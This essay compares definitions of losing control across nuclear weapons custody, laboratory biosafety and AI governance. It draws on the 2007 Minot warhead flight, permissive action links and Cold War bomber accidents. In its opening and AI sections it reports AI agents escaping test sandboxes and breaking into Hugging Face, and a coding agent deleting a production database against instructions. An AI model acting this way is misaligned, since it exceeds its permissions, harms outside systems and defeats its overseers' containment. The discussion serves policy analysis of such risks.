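# Losing control in nuclear command, biosafety rules and AI governance

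## What it means to lose control of a weapon, a pathogen or an AI system

The people responsible for something dangerous lose control of it when they can no longer direct it, account for it or contain it. Governments have had to define loss of control for nuclear weapons since 1945 and for laboratory pathogens since the 1970s. Since 2023, they and AI companies have been trying to define it for AI.

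On 30 August 2007, a US Air Force B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana carrying six nuclear warheads under its wing, reportedly without the crew's knowledge. A laboratory worker spills a culture of a dangerous bacterium on the bench, outside the ventilated safety cabinet meant to contain it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a closed-off computing environment got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

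These cases have little in common except that somebody had decided where a dangerous thing should be and it ended up somewhere else. Apart from the danger, the same is true of a parcel put in the wrong van. The bomber went exactly where its pilots steered it, and the harm was limited to "confidence and careers", according to the *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Most reported releases of dangerous pathogens make nobody ill, according to *Release of a Select Agent or Toxin*, a notice from the Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees US laboratories that work with them. The AI agents were still working on the task that OpenAI had set them, but their methods crossed its security boundaries, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

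Discussing the OpenAI episode in November 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, as the Hindustan Times reported in *‘Significant loss of control’*. Whether he is right depends on what counts as control, and there is no standard definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, searched official texts in other safety-critical fields for a definition that AI policy could borrow, and found many. In cybersecurity, the phrase covers unauthorized access to personal data. Car safety regulators use it when a vehicle leaves the path its driver intended. In the nuclear field, it can mean a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or a misplaced radioactive source. US defence texts alone apply it to an enemy obtaining a weapon, to stolen information and to mishaps in air combat.

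### Directing, holding and containing

Most of that heap sorts into three meanings.

To control something can mean to *direct* what it does, as a pilot controls an aircraft. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, trace much of the theory of this back to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who in 1948 described control as the use of communication and feedback to steer a system toward a goal. Military writers mean something close to it when they speak of a commander's authority over what subordinate units do. (Nuclear planners have their own pair of terms, positive and negative control, for the assurance that weapons will work when properly ordered and that nobody can use them otherwise.)

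Control can also mean keeping a thing in *authorized hands*, and this kind of control can fail without any malfunction, as it did in 2007. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles without warheads from Minot Air Force Base to Barksdale Air Force Base, in racks of six. A missile looks the same from outside with or without a warhead. Staff at Minot had changed the plan for which racks to send, but the change never reached the documents that the crews used in their daily work, so the crews collected a rack that still had its warheads. Four groups in turn should have checked the payloads: the crew that opened the store, the convoy crew, the crew chief at the aircraft and the aircrew. None of them did it properly. The Air Force had once also required a signature against serial numbers at each handover, but it had dropped that practice for bomber weapons while keeping it for intercontinental missile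 warheads.

Air Force crews had the warheads the whole time, but nobody had authorized the move, and the crews mistook the warheads for something else.

The last meaning of control is keeping something *behind a barrier*. Laboratories can't give orders to a bacterium, so they rely on enclosing it. The US form for reporting incidents, APHIS/CDC Form 3 (named for the federal agencies for animal and plant health and for disease control), has separate boxes for a release past the primary containment, such as the safety cabinet, past the secondary containment, such as the laboratory, and past every barrier of the facility.

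Control can easily be lost in one of these senses without being lost in another. A thief who steals a sealed vial takes it out of authorized hands but leaves the barrier intact. If a trained worker drops the same vial on the bench and it breaks, the barrier fails even though the vial never left authorized hands.

### Models, agents and sandboxes

The AI *models* discussed here are programs whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. This makes their outputs harder to predict than those of older software, which follows rules that a programmer wrote. A *frontier* model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day.

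A model by itself only returns an output, such as a paragraph of text. An *agent* is a model that somebody has connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, and left to choose a series of steps toward a task. Stix and colleagues distinguish an agent's *affordances*, the resources and opportunities through which it can affect the world, from its *permissions*, the authorizations to use them. They mention a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Presumably no technical lock enforced that instruction. If so, the failure was in directing the system, since there was no barrier for it to get past.

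A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment, typically with little or no internet connection, in which developers can run an agent and watch what it does without letting it touch anyone's real systems. A program can get out by finding a flaw in the barriers, or because the people who set up the sandbox configured it wrongly. Both happened in 2026. OpenAI's agents worked around restrictions, whereas Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their incidents to environments that somebody had misconfigured and left online, according to Tom's Guide. Meta said its incident involved no sandbox escape. That may be accurate as a description of the barriers, but the model had still altered another company's internal systems.

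### Control by whom, and at what level

Chin and colleagues think that most writing on AI loss of control doesn't first establish what control is. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which they shorten to "set and get goals". A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, or a set of such states.

The definition excludes outcomes that happen whatever anyone does, so nobody controls the sunrise. It also excludes outcomes that nobody can reliably achieve, such as winning an honest lottery, and those that physics forbids, such as traveling faster than light.

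They then separate the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* it uses to reach it. A householder is an entity, and the thermostat and boiler are the system. Four things have to hold for the entity to be in control:

1. The entity can set goals and change them when circumstances change.
2. The system runs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
3. The system has enough capacity to deal with whatever its surroundings throw at it. (A boiler too weak for a blizzard fails here, even with a perfect thermostat.)
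4. The goals of the parts do not work against the goals of the whole.

Chin and colleagues also put the idea as a function,

$$f: \{\text{goals}\} \times \{\text{systems}\} \to \{\text{yes}, \text{no}\},$$

where $f(g,s)$ is "yes" if the goal $g$ is plausible and the system $s$ is good enough to reach it reliably. An entity is in control *of a particular goal* $g$ if it has some system $s$ available for which $f(g,s)$ is "yes". Two consequences follow. The value can be "yes" even though the goal is missed in the end, so one bad outcome does not prove that control was absent. And an entity can be in control of $g$ while it is not in control of $h$, even where $h$ is a smaller goal that serves $g$.

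That second consequence formally expresses their most useful claim, that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. They imagine a delivery driver who takes a truckload of parcels over the state line and keeps them. The driver is in control, but the company is not, at least of its goal of delivering those parcels. They use the *Titanic* to illustrate levels. If the iceberg had opened only four watertight compartments, the crew would have lost control of those compartments but kept control of the ship. It opened five, and the crew lost control of the ship too. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the shipping company could still have kept control of its higher goal of getting its passengers safely to New York.

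We can read the B-52 episode in the same way. The Air Force lost control of the low-level goal that only missiles without warheads should leave storage, but not of the higher-level goal that no warhead should detonate or be stolen. People who disagree about whether the episode was a loss of control may simply be talking about different levels.

Chin and colleagues discuss an objection from two theorists, Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system and never control it, so the idea of controlling politics or public debate is a fantasy. Chin and colleagues reply that the theorists' alternative, watching how a system behaves and shaping the conditions around it, is very close to their own idea of control. That seems fair, but it makes their account so broad that a deadlocked parliament has lost some control, and so has the owner of a broken thermostat. A court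 swamped with AI-generated fake evidence can also lose control, even though no AI has gained any. What counts as "plausibly" or "reliably" depends on the context and on whoever sets the goal. Nobody could run an emergency hotline on those terms, because a reporting rule needs a criterion that a tired duty officer can check quickly, and their account does not supply one. It does show that a claim of lost control is incomplete unless it specifies who lost control, and of what.

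### Breach, harm and recovery

One of their smaller examples can illustrate the tests that actual rules use. Did a truck driver lose control if he skidded on a wet road, but then recovered, slowed down and reached his destination?

An event meets a *breach trigger* once something has passed a barrier or exceeded a permission, whether or not harm follows. By this test, the driver lost control at the moment the truck slid over the line. The spill outside the safety cabinet also meets the test, and US rules require the laboratory to report it even if everyone stays well.

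A *harm trigger* is met only when death, injury or damage has resulted, so a near miss does not count. The US Department of Homeland Security used one in 2011 to decide which dangers counted as national-level events. According to Stix and colleagues, a flood or hurricane qualified if direct losses exceeded $100 million, and a cyberattack on data qualified if they reached $1 billion. A breach in which an intruder copied all the data but caused little financial loss would not have qualified.

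A *recovery condition* is a clause that a drafter can add to either trigger. With it, an event counts as loss of control only if there is no clear way to regain control, so the case of the driver, who regained it within seconds, would not count. Some of the best-known AI definitions contain such a clause. The US rules on pathogens have no such condition for missing material. Laboratories must report a theft or loss even if they later recover the agent, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's training slides *When to Report* (2018). This makes sense, because an official who has just discovered that a vial is missing does not know whether it will be found.

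It helps to record the facts behind these tests separately. The instructions for the US form, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft (APHIS/CDC Form 3)*, have separate entries for whether a release went outside containment, whether it may have exposed anyone, and whether an infection followed. For lost material, they have entries for whether the laboratory found it again and how long it was missing. The answer can be "yes" for some of these entries and "no" for others in the same incident.

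Even a breach trigger takes effect only after something has happened. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a control system can become inadequate well before any loss results, and it is then often only a matter of time before some event exposes the weakness. Minot is a close example. Crews there had once marked racks of harmless missiles with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper placed somewhere on the rack. They had also begun hitching up the trailer before the initial check, which should take about 45 minutes, was finished. No weapon had yet gone astray, so a breach trigger would not have caught either change. The paper recommends regular audits to find this sort of decay, but the Defense Science Board noted that inspections at Minot had missed it.

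### Five questions for any definition

Anyone who writes a definition of lost control has to settle five things, or leave them for others to argue about after the accident.

1. *Whose control?* It might be that of the operator, the commander, the company, the state or humanity at large. The Board found "significant confusion" over who had the authority to move nuclear weapons, and where that is unclear it is hard to say who has lost anything.

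2. *What event counts?* The choice between a breach trigger and a harm trigger comes first. A drafter who chooses breach must still say which barrier, since a spill can leave the cabinet and never leave the room.

3. *Must it be irreversible?* This is the matter of the recovery condition, and it hides an ambiguity. Stopping a thing from doing further damage is different from undoing the damage. Stix and colleagues compare it to a row of falling dominoes, which one can interrupt midway without standing the fallen ones up again.

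4. *Does it matter whether the thing can act?* A warhead stays where people put it. A bacterium multiplies and spreads, with no plan for getting out. An agent can try one route, fail, and try another. Stix and colleagues think that other safety-critical fields have not yet meaningfully dealt with a system that might itself drive the loss.

5. *Who must know, and by when?* US laboratories have to report a release immediately, but "immediately" runs from the discovery, and a laboratory that has noticed nothing has nothing to report. With the B-52 it was a convoy crew at Barksdale, following the proper procedure, who found the warheads after the flight. By then some 36 hours had gone by in which nobody could account for them, according to PBS's *Air Force Officers Fired Over Mistaken Flying of Nuclear Warheads* (2007).

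## From 1945: positive and negative control of nuclear weapons

The US Army ran the project that built the first atomic bombs, and the military held the bombs in 1945. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave peacetime custody of nuclear weapons to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission also developed and produced the weapons. The President could still have weapons delivered to the armed services, according to Sam Belk's *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, a summary that a White House aide later sent to the national security adviser.

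Custody means responsibility for who may hold, move or get access to a weapon. It is separate from the authority to order the weapon's use, which belonged to the President. This distinction is easy to make on paper but harder to maintain once a working bomb is on an airfield abroad.

### From civilian to military custody

An early atomic bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion without a removable core of fissile material, so the government could send the rest of the weapon to the armed services overseas and hold the core back. In 1950, President Truman and the Commission agreed to do this with a number of bombs and sent the other parts to England, Guam and a few aircraft carriers, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, a site on the history of nuclear weapons. The military would get the cores only when the President authorized it, and in a war aircraft would rush them to the bases, according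 to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

Storing bombs overseas without their nuclear cores was a crude but effective way to prevent unauthorized use. An officer there could not start a nuclear war on his own, because the bombs held only conventional explosive. The drawback was that an officer with a valid order also had to wait for a plane to bring the cores.

Truman gave up part of the arrangement in April 1951, when he authorized the transfer of a small number of complete weapons to the military for use from Guam without first consulting the Commission. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, he had accepted a general rule by September 1952. Under this rule, the President kept total authority over when and how the weapons were used. The Department of Defense took custody of all bombs outside the continental United States and any it needed inside the country, and the Commission kept the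 rest.

In the Department of Defense's *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, the acting secretary argued that the forces needed custody of every completed weapon to be ready and flexible, and objected to dividing responsibility for storage, maintenance and security. The military eventually won this argument. According to the Department's handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety*, a US nuclear weapon now spends most of its life in the Department's custody, while a civilian agency designs, builds and dismantles it.

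Under the 1952 rule, only the President could decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but an officer who held a complete weapon could physically use it without permission. The only safeguard was his obedience and that of the people around him.

### Coded locks for the weapons in Europe

That gap looked worst in Europe, where the United States had placed nuclear weapons with NATO commands, some of them for allied forces to use. Kennedy wondered whether the arrangements conformed to US law. His officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon, or that somebody might make "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One", according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records. The Italian government wanted a say in the use of any nuclear weapon on its territory. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until there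 were plans to fit the weapons with locks.

Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), issued by the White House on 6 June, committed the government to buying "permissive links" for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those still to be sent. The order covered weapons for US forces as well as allied ones, so distrust of the allies cannot have been the only reason for it. The following March the programme received the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

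A *permissive action link*, or PAL, is a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon system that prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon until they enter the right code. Modern versions allow only a few tries. Engineers build them deep into the warhead, so that getting around them is difficult, though not impossible. Specialists have always accepted that a PAL delays unauthorized use and cannot rule it out, as Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, points out. (NC3 is military shorthand for nuclear command, control and communications.)

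The lock stops someone who has the weapon but not the code from arming it straight away, which is a fairly narrow assurance. This separates possession from use, much as keeping the core separate did in 1950, but the weapon can now be kept fully assembled at the front.

The lock does not stop anyone from stealing the weapon or flying it to Louisiana by mistake. It also does not stop someone who has the code but has gone mad or believed a forged order. It does not ensure that the code reaches the crew after an attack has cut the telephone lines. The weapon relies mainly on other components to prevent an accidental detonation in a fire or a crash. Since the lock only delays a thief, it helps against theft only if somebody notices that the weapon is missing and recovers it in time.

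According to *Nuclear Surety*, some US weapons have an active protection system that senses an attempt to get at critical components and destroys those components without a human decision. The owner loses a working weapon, but this prevents anyone else from getting one.

### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying problem the *always/never dilemma*. Nuclear weapons should always launch when ordered, but never without proper authorization. Measures that help meet one requirement tend to undermine the other, as Feaver and Giles David Arceneaux explain in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022).

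We can write the two halves as error rates:

$$\alpha = P(\text{no launch} \mid \text{valid order}), \qquad \beta = P(\text{use} \mid \text{no valid order}).$$

In these terms, positive control means a low $\alpha$ and negative control a low $\beta$.

In an invented example, one officer holds the code for a weapon. There is a 5% chance that a valid order fails to reach him or that he fails to carry it out, and a 0.1% chance, over some period, that he uses the code without an order. If the weapon instead needs codes from two officers, equally fallible and independent of each other, unauthorized use requires both to act without an order. Its probability, $\beta$, falls by a factor of a thousand, from 0.1% to $0.001^2$, or one in a million. But a valid order now has to succeed with both officers, so the probability that the weapon fails when it is needed, $\alpha$, nearly doubles, from 5% to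 $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%.

Other rules are possible with the same officers:

| Who must enter a code | $\alpha$: no launch when ordered | $\beta$: use without an order |
|---|---|---|
| One officer, acting alone | 5% | 0.1% |
| Both of two officers | 9.75% | 0.0001% |
| Either of two officers | 0.25% | 0.2% |
| Any two of three officers | 0.725% | 0.0003% |

The last row complicates the dilemma. Requiring any two of three officers to agree produces fewer errors of both kinds than relying on a single officer, so reducing one error rate doesn't always raise the other. The improvement requires a third officer, a third secure line and a third code to protect. Arceneaux and Feaver note that the superpowers built their command systems with "virtually unlimited resources", whereas poorer nuclear states may have to choose between buying more capable weapons and better safeguards.

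The example also assumes that the officers fail independently, which a real planner should distrust. If there is a 3% chance that a single strike kills all three, $\alpha$ can't fall below 3% however many spare officers the government trains. Similarly, if one convincing forgery would fool everybody, $\beta$ can't fall below the chance of such a forgery.

Governments differ in how many top officials it takes to authorize the use of nuclear weapons. According to Arceneaux's *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (2023), Russian procedures require the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to act together. In the United States the President alone can authorize use, although the crews who handle the weapons work under a two-person rule.

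### Who can launch, and when

A government that mainly fears $\beta$ will tend to choose *assertive* command, in which political leaders keep both the decision to use the weapons and physical control of them. Feaver's *Guarding the guardians* traces the American version to the Atomic Energy Act. Assertive command makes accidental or unauthorized use unlikely, but an enemy who kills the leaders or cuts their communications may leave the whole force useless. If a government mainly fears this outcome, it will tend to choose *delegative* command, in which lower-level commanders hold weapons they can use.

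The ability to use a nuclear weapon is different from the authority to use it. A leader can give commanders authority in advance, through a standing order that covers a case such as the death of the leadership. Commanders can also have the ability without the authority. Cold War missile submarines are the standard example. According to Narang, an American crew could have launched after losing contact with Washington. US crews now need a code from outside the submarine, according to *Nuclear Surety*, but British submarines still carry everything their crews need to launch.

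Narang thinks the choice between assertive and delegative command has misled people, because every state must hand over the ability to use its weapons before it can fire them, and what matters is when it does so. Arceneaux and Feaver agree and add a middle type, *conditional* command, in which leaders keep tight control of the weapons in peacetime and hand over the ability to use them early in a crisis.

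In Narang's judgment, Pakistan would probably loosen its control over nuclear weapons in a crisis, although outsiders have to infer much of this. In peacetime it appears to store its weapons centrally, with the components apart. Its short-range Nasr missiles are meant to stop an Indian tank advance, so they would be useless in a depot once the tanks were moving. If India mobilized, Pakistan would probably assemble the missiles and send them toward the front. There might then be no physical control to stop the crews from firing. The crews would still need orders from the centre, but India might be jamming communications.

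Arceneaux and Feaver see three dangers in this sort of switch. An adversary may mistake the preparations for an attack. Military commanders gain influence over nuclear decisions just when politicians may want to calm things down. The handover also happens when everyone's information is at its worst.

China seems to take the opposite approach, keeping central control until very late in a war, even after absorbing a nuclear strike. According to Narang, this means accepting a higher risk that the force will *fail safe*, with the weapons staying inert if no order comes. A force *fails deadly* if the people holding the weapons can still use them when central command stops communicating.

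The United States widely delegated the ability to use nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and it did not install permissive action links (PALs) on its weapons in Europe until the 1960s. Its leaders thought that battlefield weapons would deter the Soviet Union only if commanders could use them after communications had failed, and they trusted their crews and procedures to prevent misuse. Narang thinks that the weakness of such a well-built system is complacency, and cites the 2007 incident at Minot Air Force Base as an example.

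### Perimeter

The Soviet leadership had reason to fear a sudden strike on Moscow. It could have given its commanders launch authority in advance, but this would have meant trusting them. The Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, was another way to ensure retaliation. Public information about it comes largely from former Soviet officers and engineers, whose accounts differ on how much of it was automatic.

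In the usual version, the leaders activate the system during a crisis. Sensors then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions. If the sensors detect such signs and the links to the high command have failed, the power to launch passes to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew can fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missile force as they fly over it.

Perimeter favours "always". It lowers $\alpha$ in the case where assertive command does worst, when the leaders are dead and communications are cut. It may also raise $\beta$, since a false sensor reading and a communications failure in the same crisis could leave the decision to a crew with no one to consult. Defenders of the system reply that it makes a mistaken launch *less* likely, because leaders who expect to be dead in ten minutes can wait out an ambiguous radar warning only if they are sure of retaliation.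 This is a serious argument, but it depends on leaders trusting the system enough to wait, which has never been tested.

### Two meanings of "positive control"

Scholars of nuclear command such as Narang use "positive control" to mean a low $\alpha$. A force that leans toward positive control would "fail deadly" without central orders.

US manuals also use "positive control" to mean keeping hold of a weapon. Under *Nuclear Surety*, whoever has custody must secure the weapon so that "positive control is maintained at all times". The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Security Manual* (2016) requires commanders to keep "complete and positive physical U.S. custody and control", and also applies "positive control" to the people and vehicles that enter and leave a storage area. In this sense "positive" means something like active and verified. The manual's definition of *use control* begins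 with "positive measures to prevent" arming or launching a weapon without a proper order. Narang calls this prevention negative control.

The difference matters when somebody claims that a safeguard improves positive control. Putting a bomb in a deeper vault improves positive control in the manual's sense but may worsen it in Narang's, because the crew will take longer to get the bomb out.

### Denying access and regaining control

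The phrase "loss of control" appears in the US rules for guarding weapons. The Nuclear Weapon Security Standard has four objectives, according to *Nuclear Surety*:

- to deny unauthorized access to nuclear weapons;
- to prevent loss of control of them;
- to prevent damage to them;
- to prevent an unauthorized nuclear detonation and, as far as possible, radioactive contamination.

The 2016 manual's glossary defines "access", "recapture", "recovery" and "immediate", but not "loss of control", so the reader has to infer its meaning from the rest of the manual. In the list of objectives, it is clearly distinct from access, damage and detonation. The Standard's two basic tenets, however, link loss of control to access. The first is to deny unauthorized access, and the second is that, if denial fails, the forces must "take any and all actions necessary" to regain control immediately. Control has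 to be lost before it can be regained, so in practice the duty treats successful access as a loss of control.

Access means being close enough to a weapon to have an opportunity to tamper with it or damage it, whether or not the intruder does either. If no other safeguards are in place, being inside the exclusion area, the space immediately around the weapon, is enough. This is a tight breach trigger. An attacker who fires a rocket at the building from outside the area has not gained access, although he may do much more damage than an intruder.

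The manual's scheme for stopping an intruder depends on time. Guards have to detect him, barriers have to delay him, and an armed response force, normally of at least 15 people, has to reach him before he reaches the weapon. In symbols, the site is adequate against a given attack if

$$T_{\text{delay after detection}} > T_{\text{response}}.$$

A barrier's delay counts only after the intruder has been detected. If a fence takes ten minutes to cut through but the alarm is on the far side, the fence is worth nothing, because nobody sets out to respond during those ten minutes. According to the manual, the same is true of any barrier an intruder passes before anyone has noticed him. The manual also treats detection as incomplete until somebody has assessed what set off the alarm.

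If the intruder gets through, the manual calls for recapture or recovery. *Recapture* means regaining control of a weapon that a hostile force or unauthorized person has seized but that is still within the site, the base or the route it was travelling. *Recovery* means regaining control of a weapon that has left those boundaries, including finding it "if necessary". Local commanders must plan for both and practise them. The manual defines "immediate" as without any loss of time and without regard to anything that might hold the action back. Forces are not to let fear of radioactive contamination deter them from stopping an adversary, so regaining control sooner takes priority over avoiding contamination.

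In this scheme, loss of control is an event that people have a duty to reverse. It has already happened when the alarm is raised, and it still counts if the guards recover the weapon within five minutes. The prospect of recovery doesn't affect whether control was lost, although it would under a definition with a recovery condition.

The duty does depend on somebody knowing, and during the flight from Minot nobody did.

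The manual's security programme also aims to ensure that the weapons are "operationally available" to the President. Sealing every warhead in concrete would deny access and prevent theft but fail this objective. The manual does not use the phrase "loss of control" for a weapon that can't be fired, but US surety policy requires a weapon to detonate on its target when the President authorizes it and never to detonate otherwise. If control includes being able to direct something, a President who gives a valid order and gets no launch has lost control of the arsenal, even if every warhead is present and under guard.

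### Rules on AI in launch decisions

Human control over launch was official policy before the recent rules on AI. In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States told the United Nations that they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that their paper did not mention AI. The State Department put similar wording into the draft of a political declaration on military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

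In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed, in Shanahan's summary, that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. The agreement is not binding and does not define human judgment in a way an outsider could test. Even with such a definition, it would be hard to verify because governments closely guard the details of their command systems.

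Congress added its own statement to the defence act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed on 23 December 2024 (Arms Control Association, *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*). It is now US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, whether through the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, or the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in the execution of the President's decisions (U.S. Congress, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) described the section as requiring positive human action, which is a little stronger than the text. The section sets no penalty for violations and doesn't require anyone to report them. It also endorses AI for other nuclear work, such as securing early-warning networks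 and modelling how weapons function.

"Positive" here has a further meaning, a deliberate act by a person, so a launch can't follow from someone's silence or failure to object. This requirement mainly protects negative control. It also worsens $\alpha$, because an enemy can kill or cut off the person who must act. Perimeter, as usually described, might even meet the requirement, since a human crew makes the final move, though by then sensors would have supplied nearly everything the crew knew.

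The difference between "informing" and "executing" is important. The 2022 statement covers both, whereas the clause on human action in section 1638 covers only execution. Shanahan thinks the danger is mostly in informing. Writing in September 2025, he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but he considered its use in neighbouring systems all but certain. There are many such systems. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. An error in one could spread through the others, and people under extreme time pressure tend to trust a machine's output. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use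 AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to human authority.

Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in the assessments behind nuclear options. If they don't, a President could make every decision personally, as the policy requires, without knowing that an AI system had influenced the assessment of the attack.

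## From 1958: nuclear accidents and the rules for design and reporting

Codes and chains of command guard against people using a nuclear weapon without an order, but not against accidents such as the breakup of the aircraft carrying it. Around 1960, the US Air Force began keeping nuclear-armed B-52 bombers in the air day and night, so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Some of the bombers on this "airborne alert" crashed.

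Bomb designers were also replacing the removable core with a *sealed pit*, in which the fissile material sits permanently inside a shell of high explosive. A crash could set off the explosive and scatter plutonium, and safety engineers worried that a bad enough crash might cause a nuclear detonation, according to the National Security Archive.

### Four accidents

The bomb lost off Tybee Island, Georgia, was still of the older kind. On 5 February 1958, a B-47 bomber collided with a fighter near Savannah, and the crew could not land the damaged aircraft with the bomb aboard. They dropped it into Wassaw Sound, where it still lies somewhere under the sea bed, and then landed safely. The bomb had no nuclear capsule, so a nuclear explosion was impossible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Of Bent Spears and Broken Arrows* (2008).

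Nobody stole this bomb, and the crew knew at once that it was gone. It hurt no one, so a harm trigger would not cover the event. But the Air Force never found the bomb, so the event would count as a loss of control even under a definition with a recovery condition. The crew's decision would be legitimate under today's rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) allows crews to jettison a weapon in an emergency, but it also counts jettisoning as a nuclear weapon accident, so the crew would still have an accident to report.

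On 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. Centrifugal force pulled the lanyards that connected one of them to the cockpit. Its parachute opened, its battery came on, and it went through the normal arming sequence as it fell, except that one switch was still set to "safe", according to laboratory reports published by the National Security Archive. It landed almost intact.

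Parker Jones of Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, reviewed the accident in 1969 under the heading "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb". The bomb had four safety mechanisms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). One had no effect in the air, and the breakup of the aircraft disabled two more. Only the fourth remained, which Jones called a "simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch".

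The other bomb's parachute never opened, so it did not get as far through the sequence. But the impact with the ground moved its switch to "armed", according to an Archive summary reposted by Free Government Information, and also damaged the switch's contacts. Between them, the two bombs had gone through almost every step toward an explosion.

The bombs could not reliably distinguish a crash from an attack. Jones warned that a disintegrating B-52 was likely to release its bombs in "a near normal fashion", so a safety device that checked for signs of a normal release would probably detect them in a crash too.

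On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft near Palomares, on the Spanish coast. Seven airmen died and four bombs fell. The arming safeguards worked, but the high explosive in two of the bombs went off on impact and contaminated the countryside with radioactive material. The United States took away some 2.8 million pounds (about 1,270 tonnes) of soil and vegetation. Searchers found the third bomb intact on land. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they needed three months to find the fourth, in the Mediterranean.

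Two years later, on 21 January 1968, fire broke out in the cabin of a B-52 near Thule Air Base in Greenland. Most of the crew escaped. The aircraft crashed onto the sea ice, where the explosives in its four bombs detonated and scattered plutonium. Greenland was Danish territory, and Denmark's declared policy banned nuclear weapons on its soil in peacetime. The crash was therefore a failure of control for the Danish state as well as for the Air Force.

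Only two accidents on the official US list, Palomares and Thule, spread nuclear material widely, according to Reese's *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a report for a military medical course. The Air Force ended airborne alert in 1968, seven years after Goldsboro, as the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2013) noted. Reese's account of that decision mentions the accidents, the rising cost, and the arrival of long-range missiles that could do part of the bombers' job.

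### Designing for the crash

In 1968, the Department of Defense also set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation. The Department of Defense's safety manual still contains them:

- In normal conditions, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, it must not exceed one in a million per accident or exposure.
- If the high explosive goes off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds (1.8 kg) of TNT must not exceed one in a million. A weapon that meets this limit is *one-point safe*.

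"Normal" conditions can include temperatures of minus 180 degrees Fahrenheit and a two-inch drop in a container. "Abnormal" ones include fires, lightning, bullets and aircraft crashes. Both limits apply before anyone sends the signals that prepare the weapon for use. Once a bomb has received its pre-arming signal, the manual allows a higher risk, up to a one-in-a-thousand chance that the bomb detonates early and endangers the aircraft that dropped it.

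One-point safety works because a nuclear explosion in these weapons requires the high explosive to go off all around the fissile material at the same moment and squeeze it evenly. A fire or an impact will usually set off the explosive at one spot, and the uneven blast then tears the device apart. The manual requires one-point safety to come from the nuclear design itself, without any added safing device.

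The two limits on premature detonation cover component malfunctions when no input signals arrive except a few specified ones, such as those for monitoring. They do not include the chance that somebody sends a real arming signal by mistake or out of malice. Other rules cover that risk, such as the one requiring two people at every operation. The manual's glossary defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without "absolute assurance" that it will not happen.

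Engineers meet the limits largely by keeping stray electricity away from the detonators. The Department of Defense's handbook groups their methods under four themes. One of them, *isolation*, means enclosing the critical components in a barrier that blocks lightning and power surges. Some electricity must still get through for the weapon to work, so the barrier has gateways called *strong links*. These are switches built to stay open, blocking current, through severe heat, shock and high voltage.

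*Incompatibility* means that a strong link closes only when it receives its own complicated pattern of long and short pulses, which neither lightning nor static would produce. A wrong pattern makes it lock. A person has to supply one of the patterns, which the weapon does not store. The other often comes from sensors that detect the weapon's proper flight path. If the Goldsboro bombs had worked this way, a few pulls on a lanyard would not have taken them far toward detonation.

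A hot enough fire will melt any barrier, so designers want *inoperability*. They include a *weak link*, a part that the weapon needs to detonate but that fails at a fairly low level of heat or damage. Ideally, it sits right beside the strong link, so that both are exposed to the same fire and the weak link fails first. *Independence* means using two strong links with different patterns, so that a flaw that defeats one will not necessarily defeat the other.

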